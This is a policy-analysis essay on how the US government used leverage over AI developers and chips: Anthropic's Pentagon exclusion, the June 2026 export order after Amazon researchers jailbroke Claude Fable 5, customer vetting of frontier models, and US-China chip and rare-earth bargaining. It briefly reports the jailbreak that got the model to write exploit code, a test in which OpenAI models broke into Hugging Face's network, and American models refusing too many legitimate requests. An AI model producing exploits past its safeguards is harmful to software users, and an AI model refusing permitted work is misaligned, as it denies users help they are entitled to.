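Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, and its files recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the risk assessment. Lin added that a public example works by deterring others, in this case presumably AI companies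 and defence contractors.

The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, and it found no connection between the exclusion and Anthropic's public advocacy. In April the same judges had traced the determination to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The order of events gives this view some support. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to a contract term and a deadline. Anthropic had also campaigned for AI safety for years without losing its government work.

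The courts were judging different measures as well as different statutes. Lin considered Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation together, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from military systems. The ban and the order to contractors make more sense as punishment, because the refusal can't easily explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to close its Claude account.

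Punishing critics is legally very different from punishing companies that refuse a demand, because the First Amendment protects criticism. The difference matters much less to the bargaining, because either motive gives a government a reason to punish a company that will never comply. In the earlier example, the state gained more by deterring other firms than it lost by carrying out the punishment. Hegseth also had his own credibility to protect once he had set a deadline. These motives can't be completely separated using the record, but the breadth of the February measures is good evidence that officials wanted to influence others besides Anthropic.

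It is harder to tell whether the warning worked. xAI and OpenAI reached agreements with the Pentagon that week, but both had been negotiating before Hegseth's threat. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told Lin of the same fear, and said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. This fear may deter further refusals, but it may also persuade some companies to avoid military work from the start.

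The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for developers that commit to refusing. Under the majority's reading, a supplier is a risk if it might prevent its product from doing what the government needs. A developer that makes its refusal more believable, for example by training it into the model, therefore also strengthens the government's legal case for excluding it. The developer can still refuse, but it can't expect a firmer refusal to protect it from exclusion.

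Congress could remove the penalty for refusing contract terms. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence spending bill under consideration in July would have barred the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for such a refusal. The Pentagon could still end a contract under such a law, but that would do little harm to a company of Anthropic's size.

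### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic's largest claimed losses are forecasts of what would happen if all the measures took effect, and Lin's injunction prevented most of that. The losses it could document were smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

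The government cited reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because she had already blocked the measures by then. The reports are therefore a poor guide to how harmful the full punishment would have been, but they suggest that Anthropic's actual losses were small relative to its growth. The company still listed on the stock market in November 2026, although the listing does not show how much more investors would have paid without the exclusion.

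The surviving designation is also much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Mondaq, it applies only to work under particular Pentagon contracts, and only after a contracting officer gives written instructions. A defence contractor can still use Claude for other customers or in its back office, though it should be ready to document the separation. As of mid-October, according to Steptoe, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

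The government had to pay to replace Claude, including in the classified systems where it had been the only model. The Pentagon's deadline to stop using Anthropic's products was 30 September, almost seven months after the determination. Contractors had to find out where they were using Claude and rebuild some of their products, and their trade associations complained of terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. There is no public estimate of the total cost of this work.

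Meanwhile, parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US Central Command used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. The six-month phase-out allowed this, but Central Command's use of Claude suggests that commanders still trusted a model the Pentagon was about to call an unacceptable risk. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed senior officials on it. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to press reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos.

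Mythos gave the government a reason to cooperate with Anthropic again, which the older models it already had did not. Anthropic extended access to government partners without making it conditional on ending the designation. It also committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. This helped its argument in court that it was not an adversary, but it also let the government keep the exclusion and still get the new model.

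## What happened when the US government cut off access to AI models?

In June 2026, two months after White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, the government ordered Anthropic to stop letting foreigners use its two newest models. The order restricted what Anthropic could supply, whereas the Pentagon had earlier wanted it to supply more than it was willing to. Anthropic stood to lose its foreign customers, and foreign users and allied governments lost access to the models without being consulted.

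### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of this capability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

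Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. The White House consulted the National Security Agency, which said it thought someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

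Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much notice the company got. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited only a "national security threat". According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.

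Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

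Lutnick relied on a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence services might use, but Anthropic said he gave no specific details of the concern. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials feared someone in China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organisation had done so or how. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. BIS had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence.

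### Was the danger real?

The government argues that Anthropic was selling a model with unusual hacking ability, that officials had evidence of a way past its safeguards, and that the company would not act. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that officials had warned Amodei and that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If a foreign intelligence service could already use the model, waiting for a public rulemaking would have given it months of access.

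Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could also write the one exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. It warned that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, they would have to stop releasing new models.

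More than 100 security experts made similar points in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed them to repair old code before attackers could exploit it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Another critic, Zack Korman, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

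The order denied attackers very little if weaker models can do what Amazon's researchers made Fable 5 do. But Anthropic tested only the technique in Amazon's report. The NSA was reportedly concerned that someone could remove the safeguards altogether, which would have mattered much more. Anthropic said nobody had found a jailbreak that broad, although it expected somebody eventually would.

### The terms of return

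On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

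By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and compute for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of these promises were to continue work it was already doing.

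The government's power to issue the order is doubtful. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who prompts a model never sees its weights or source code, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers. Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which made a court ruling less likely. While the power remains untested, officials can keep using it in negotiations, as they can with the Defense Production Act.

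### Choosing who gets GPT-5.6

While the order was still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by SAN. Lutnick personally pressed Sam Altman to get other agencies' approval before this limited release. OpenAI complied, but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

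In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers had chosen these partners themselves, Anthropic through its Glasswing programme and OpenAI through Daybreak. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

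The two descriptions can be reconciled. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, so a developer could decline without breaking a law. But the scheme was voluntary only in a limited sense, because Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow this route.

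In August five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, legal powers and appeals process, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, vowed to use executive tools including export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. His threat was broader than Kessler's, which was tied to the release of dangerous models. Michael spoke of checking the companies' behaviour, which could cover a dispute over contract terms like the one that led to Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

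### Leverage over the developer

Anthropic held out against the Pentagon for months but complied with the export order within hours. A commitment to refuse can frustrate a government that wants a developer to do something, but it didn't help here because the government wanted Anthropic to stop and could make continuing a crime.

Anthropic lost all its customers for the two models under the June ban on foreign access, although in principle such a ban cuts off only foreign customers. The ban also barred the company's foreign researchers from using the models. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* compared keeping the controls to telling Anthropic to stop developing future models, and therefore predicted that the government would soon lift the controls.

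The quick reversal could have weakened later threats by suggesting that the government couldn't tolerate the effects of a cut-off for long. Suppose a developer would lose 10 by letting officials vet its early customers, and 60 if the government cut off its model for a year. If it thinks releasing the model without approval carries a 5% chance of a year-long cut-off, its expected loss is 3, so it releases the model. If the events of June raise its estimate to 50%, the expected loss is 30, so it accepts the vetting. But if it expects every cut-off to end after 19 days whatever it does, it would lose only about 3 from a cut-off, and would again release the model without approval.

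The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had fixed the flaw and made its promises, so a developer that refused to cooperate could not count on the same treatment. Anthropic's experience strengthened both parts of the threat by showing other developers that the government would act within hours and that cooperation would end the punishment. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve its customers.

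OpenAI's compliance is only moderate evidence that the threat worked. In *Locked Down*, Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht thinks developers comply partly because they fear what the administration would otherwise do, and partly because their own models increasingly alarm them. He also expects that when the government intervenes, officials will overreach, retreat under criticism, and keep some of the new control. The June order fits this pattern well, since the controls ended but the vetting remained.

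Carrying out the threat also hurt the United States. American companies lost access to the models along with everyone else, and the security experts argued that this left their software easier to attack. Much of the harm arose because Anthropic couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality, the next order could exempt American customers. The threat of such an order would be more credible because it would do less harm to the United States, but the developer would also lose less if it were carried out.

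### Leverage over foreign users

The United States asked nothing of the foreign users it cut off, so for them the order was denial. But it showed allies what a later threat to cut them off would involve. The immediate harm was modest, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. AI Frontiers also judged that most work in the European economy, apart from some cyberdefence, didn't need the most capable models.

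In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The June cutoff was therefore not the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, although the technology research firm Gartner described it that way. But Italy was regulating its own market, whereas in June the supplier's government cut off users in other countries, whose own governments had no part in the decision.

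Cutting off allies hurt the United States mainly by damaging its reputation as a supplier. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* notes that allies had come to expect leading American technology to remain available. The senators warned that customers who can't predict the next interruption will avoid building American models into important work.

The quick return of access strengthened future threats against developers more than future threats against allies. Washington restored access because of what Anthropic did, and allies could not have regained it sooner by cooperating. In late June, the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while Washington was still restricting their access to the models. The EU was still seeking access to Mythos on 1 July, according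 to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). If cooperative allies lose access anyway, they have less reason to make concessions to keep it. An official from the United Arab Emirates asked for trusted partners to have a part in setting the controls, which would give them more assurance that cooperating would preserve their access.

The short interruption also gave foreign customers only a weak reason to leave for good. In the earlier example, the best model was worth 100 a year to a customer and the best open-weight model 60. The customer loses about 5 in a 19-day cut-off, but would lose 40 every year by switching permanently to the open-weight model. It should stay, but may want to keep the open-weight model ready, since that would recover about 3 of the 5. A bank whose fraud checks stop working could lose far more in 19 days than 19 days' worth of the model's annual value, so it would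 pay more for a backup.

### Can foreign users leave?

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney responded to the shutdown by saying it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). The quickest remedy is to add a second supplier. The EU said it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos. Having two suppliers protects the EU if one company fails or withdraws, but the US government has authority over both, and it was restricting OpenAI's newest model that same month.

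Users who download a model's weights are more independent, because nobody can switch off a file they already have. Running a model also takes much less compute than training one, so many governments and large companies could do it on chips they already own. The best open-weight models, which are largely Chinese, are behind the frontier, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the most capable Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the network of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate because, according to the senators, American models had refused too many of its requests.

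Customers that lose access can therefore switch to open-weight models for work that existing models can do. These models are less useful to a ministry that needs the newest cyber capabilities, and it would get better versions only if Chinese companies kept publishing them. The senators also warned of censorship and espionage. Running a model on one's own isolated computers reduces the risk of espionage, but the model may still give censored answers.

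Building a frontier model at home would require far more compute. Leicht told Reed that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and technology to keep meaningful independence, and that public purchasing could give their developers a secure market. These projects would take years, and most of the chips would have to come from American designers, whose sales Washington can restrict. The EU's plan for "tech sovereignty", which includes more data centres and chip production, was not a response to the shutdown, because the EU had announced it beforehand, in early June.

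Judith Dada proposed in the *Economist* that allies instead pool what the United States needs from them, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory, and bargain for access to American models. This would give them leverage while they still relied on those models. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, supports the idea but accepts that the United States might draw members away from such a coalition one by one, and that a joint model-building project could fail the same way.

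Leicht doubts that any of this would restrain Washington soon. He told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. A developer that wanted to escape American controls would need to train its models elsewhere, and no ally has enough compute. In *The Wrong Lever*, adakonig reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that an off switch works only on models whose owners obey and that using it pushes people towards models nobody can switch off.

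Both can be right, because developers need enormous amounts of compute to leave and many users need only a model file and a modest number of chips. If enough users did leave, the government would also lose some of its power over developers, since a company with few foreign customers would lose less from a ban on serving them. There is little evidence yet that users are leaving. The senators noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched.

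## Can states use chips and chip materials as leverage?

Foreign customers can download a model, but training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China, sometimes to limit China's computing power (denial) and sometimes to trade access for concessions (coercion). China has responded by limiting its own purchases of American chips and restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need.

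### Denying chips or trading them

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three American strategies for AI exports. Under a strategy of control, the United States keeps the best technology within a small group of allies. Under diffusion, it sells the technology widely so that other countries come to rely on American products. Under leverage, it sells the technology in return for concessions, such as stricter security at data centres or a break with the Chinese company Huawei. The paper is mainly about countries like the United Arab Emirates, but the United States faces the same choice with China.

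People who expect AI to transform military power within a few years tend to favour control, because even a short delay to a rival could matter a great deal, while those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy tend to favour diffusion. Supporters of leverage have a reason to bargain soon, because the US will get less in exchange for its chips as Chinese production grows.

Denying a country chips to limit its computing power conflicts with using the same chips as leverage. China has a reason to make concessions only if the United States might lift its ban in return, and a ban that is open to negotiation may not last. Suppose a ban keeps 100 units of computing power out of China each year. Over five years it would keep out 500 units, but only 200 if officials traded it away after two years. The concession would then have to be worth more to the United States than keeping out the other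 300 units.

A trade can still benefit both countries. Suppose China gains 30 from extra chips and the United States loses 40 in security, while the United States gains 50 from a steady supply of rare earths and China loses 25 in leverage. If they exchange the two, the United States has a net gain of 10 and China has a net gain of 5. But if the security loss from the chips is actually 60, the United States has a net loss of 10. Much of the disagreement in Washington is about the size of that security loss.

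Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips will be a chokepoint for long, citing smuggling, algorithms that achieve more with less computing power, and the growing value of small models that companies can use widely. It also says that changes in US policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

This argument is stronger against relying on chips for decades than against trading access to them now. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Better algorithms also help the developers that have more chips. Chatham House recommends adding limits on who can use powerful models and rent computing power, so that a rival has to get around several controls at once.

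### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. Its officials described the policy as a "high fence" around a "small yard" of military technology, promising to restrict only a narrow set of goods. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made slightly weaker versions that the rules allowed. Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War. The administration tightened the rules in 2023, and Nvidia designed another permitted chip, the H20.

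The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia disclosed a related charge of $5.5 billion (dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026)). By August the administration had reversed its restrictions on both the H20 and American chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. Nvidia also agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that denial is less effective when governments trade export controls as "negotiating chits".

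In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much more capable chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seem to have hoped the sales would slow China's push to make its own chips, while the newer Blackwell chips remained unavailable to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

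Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the conditions of the January 2026 rule. Officials would review each application, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States would test the chips. The government would also collect a 25% import tariff. The chips had to enter the United States first because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

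A government that takes a share of each sale has some reason to allow more sales, but the revenue here was small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so the tariff would have raised at most about $600 million. The payments may have had a larger effect by weakening the case for denying China the chips. They did nothing to reduce the security risk, and allies that had given up sales on security grounds could see that Washington would accept that risk if it was paid.

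In July 2026 the US government described H200 exports to China as minimal, and the first deliveries followed in August. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them to China, but did not explain why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of the sales, had lost his post as chief executive the week before.

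At the end of November the United States was still willing to consider licences for the H200, but Nvidia was not using them. Blackwell chips remained off limits, though Trump suggested China might get them in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). The new rule on remote access also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries.

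Diplomacy influenced the timing of these controls. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* relays reports that Trump put off tougher limits before he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump told reporters he didn't think you wanted to "insult China just before you get there".

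The remote-access rule may cost the United States little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, but Kress said that other customers were waiting for the chips and that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, a US threat to keep withholding chips is easy to believe.

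The assurance is much weaker. BIS now says its rules have forbidden renting such chips to Chinese companies since 2023, although many firms had thought this was legal (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). A buyer has less reason to make concessions for access if officials may later decide that the access was never lawful.

### Beijing's limits on American chips

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, and when Washington approved the H200, they limited purchases of that chip too. In December they asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s the companies needed, and considered allowing purchases only if the companies also bought Chinese chips. By May 2026 the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows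 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

In July, officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy a limited number of H200 chips for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and that they should run models on Chinese chips where possible. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China.

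By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so Beijing rather than Washington was the main obstacle to moving these chips into mainland China.

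The shortage raised costs for Chinese developers. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times the price a year earlier, or an increase of about $75,000 per chip. Beijing's limits contributed to the increase, as did rapidly rising demand for AI and American restrictions on better alternatives.

A numerical example shows why a government might still choose to limit purchases. Suppose American chips would be worth 100 a year to China and Chinese chips 60. If China buys American chips freely, its own chipmakers lose customers, and its fallback drops to 30. If the probability of a cut-off is r, buying freely is worth 100 − 70r on average, which is better than refusing all American chips only if r is below 57%. Suppose limited purchases are worth 80 and keep the fallback at 60. They are then worth 80 − 20r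 on average, which is better than buying freely if r is above 40%. With limited purchases, China would lose only 20 in a cut-off instead of 70, so an American threat would be much weaker.

Beijing's limits also reduced what the United States could get for lifting its own, because offering to allow H200 sales gives Washington little bargaining power if the Chinese government doesn't want its companies to buy many.

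But China still depended on American computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allowed, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. When Washington restricted access to chips in other countries, the Chinese government objected strongly and threatened countermeasures. It would have had little reason to do so if Chinese companies no longer needed those chips.

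Distrust explains part of Beijing's policy. Engadget reports that officials feared the H200s might have hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States. That route let Washington collect its tariff, but it also made the chips harder to sell. Fear of a cut-off explains less of the policy, because chips in a Malaysian data centre are exposed to American rules, while chips on the mainland are beyond Washington's reach. If Beijing had worried only about losing supply, it should have brought home as many chips as it could. Keeping them abroad makes more sense as a way to reserve the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers.

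### When the leader can change its mind

*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models US chip controls as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The United States leads by choosing how strict to make its controls, on a continuous scale. The article concludes that the United States can use its advantage in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. It adds that the United States needs enough power over its allies to keep them aligned with its policy, but not so much that it traps them in policies against their interests.

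A leader benefits from moving first only if the follower believes the move is final. The invented payoffs below show what happens otherwise.

| | China relies on American chips | China builds its own |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps selling | US 6, China 6 | US 3, China 4 |
| US cuts off supply | US 8, China 0 | US 4, China 3 |

If the United States could bind itself to keep selling, China would rely on American chips, because it would get a payoff of 6 instead of the 4 it gets from building its own. But once China depended on American chips, the United States could raise its own payoff from 6 to 8 by cutting them off. China expects this and builds its own chips. The United States then prefers to cut off supply, and it gets 4 instead of 6 because it was free to change its policy.

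The officials who hoped H200 sales would keep China dependent needed China to believe that the sales would last, but Washington had restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months. Trump's promises may be even less credible since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many Democrats want tighter controls.

The order of moves is another simplification, since China acted as the leader when it set import limits and when it restricted minerals. Treating each country as a single player is also a simplification. The US Treasury and Commerce Department disagreed over how strict to be, and Chinese technology companies wanted chips that their government kept out.

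### Rare earths and the truce

China also has a chokepoint, its supply of critical minerals. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's rare earths for magnets and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week.

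The dispute escalated that autumn. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced controls on more rare earths and on some foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi then agreed to a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, before the most severe measures took effect.

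| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | The October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | The rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries, and port fees on Chinese ships |
| Also gave | A promise to buy American soybeans | Lower tariffs |
| Kept | Licences for the seven rare earths, and a ban on mineral exports for US military use | The main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines |

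China's threat seems to have worked, at least in part. The United States suspended a security measure that it had introduced only weeks earlier. Its reversal on the H20 had also followed pressure over minerals, although Nvidia had lobbied hard for that too. But the United States kept the controls it had built since 2022.

The United States has complained that China did not honour their deal, and in November 2026 Bessent urged China to implement its commitments "fully and immediately". Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75% below their level before the controls, according to CSIS figures in a CNN report that HeadTopics published in Japanese as *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the drop came from refused licences and how much from buyers finding other sources or cutting back.

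Even a fair exchange of chips for rare earths would leave China with more leverage the next time. If the United States sells China 100,000 chips in return for a year's supply of rare earths, China will still have the chips at the end of the year, but American factories will have used up most of the metals. American companies could protect themselves by stockpiling, but a licensing system that lets them buy only what they need for current orders makes this difficult.

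China has also preserved its threat by renewing the truce for short periods. In November 2026 it extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027, and later that month it extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the second extension did not remove the wider licensing system (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

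That extension came a week after China threatened to retaliate for the rule on remote access. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing needed to stop a spiral of new controls and saw Trump as its best option for doing so. Reimposing the mineral controls would have ended the truce and weakened the officials in Washington who were friendliest to China. But the United States did not reciprocate China's restraint, and announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods the day after the extension.

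### The allies' part

The United States alone can't withhold everything China needs. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply other machines and chemicals, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips that Nvidia designs. The US government claims authority over many foreign products that contain or depend on American technology, but it needs the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments to enforce the rules and to restrict products that American law doesn't reach.

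Their interests differ. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes their positions in 2025:

- The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China. It has kept EUV machines out of China and tightened its rules on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines under American pressure, but it declined to intervene when Washington criticised ASML for filling Chinese orders for DUV machines.
- Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to the United States. Its export rules avoid naming China, and it resisted American requests to restrict chemicals.
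- Taiwan depends on American protection but trades heavily with China and fears retaliation. Washington gave TSMC a waiver to keep supplying its factory in China.

China can punish governments that join in. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order giving it control in November. The dispute was over the management of one company, but it showed the Netherlands that China could hurt European industry by withholding cheap chips as well as rare minerals.

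The Cold War offers a longer record of joint withholding. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated controls on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and each decision applied to all of them at the same time. They also shared an enemy, and trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10% of their total trade.

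CoCom had trouble even under these conditions. Members could ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s there were thousands a year. In the most famous breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. A joint refusal by AI developers could similarly collapse if some of them heard a rumour that another was cooperating.

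CoCom's members also distinguished between denial and coercion. They agreed to keep military technology from the Soviet Union, but resisted when Washington tried to add or relax controls to influence Soviet policy on, for example, Afghanistan. European companies complained that they couldn't plan around controls that the United States kept imposing and lifting. Today's allies have a similar complaint about the H200. The Dutch government will find it harder to justify asking ASML to give up Chinese sales for security reasons if Washington trades its own controls for minerals or soybeans.

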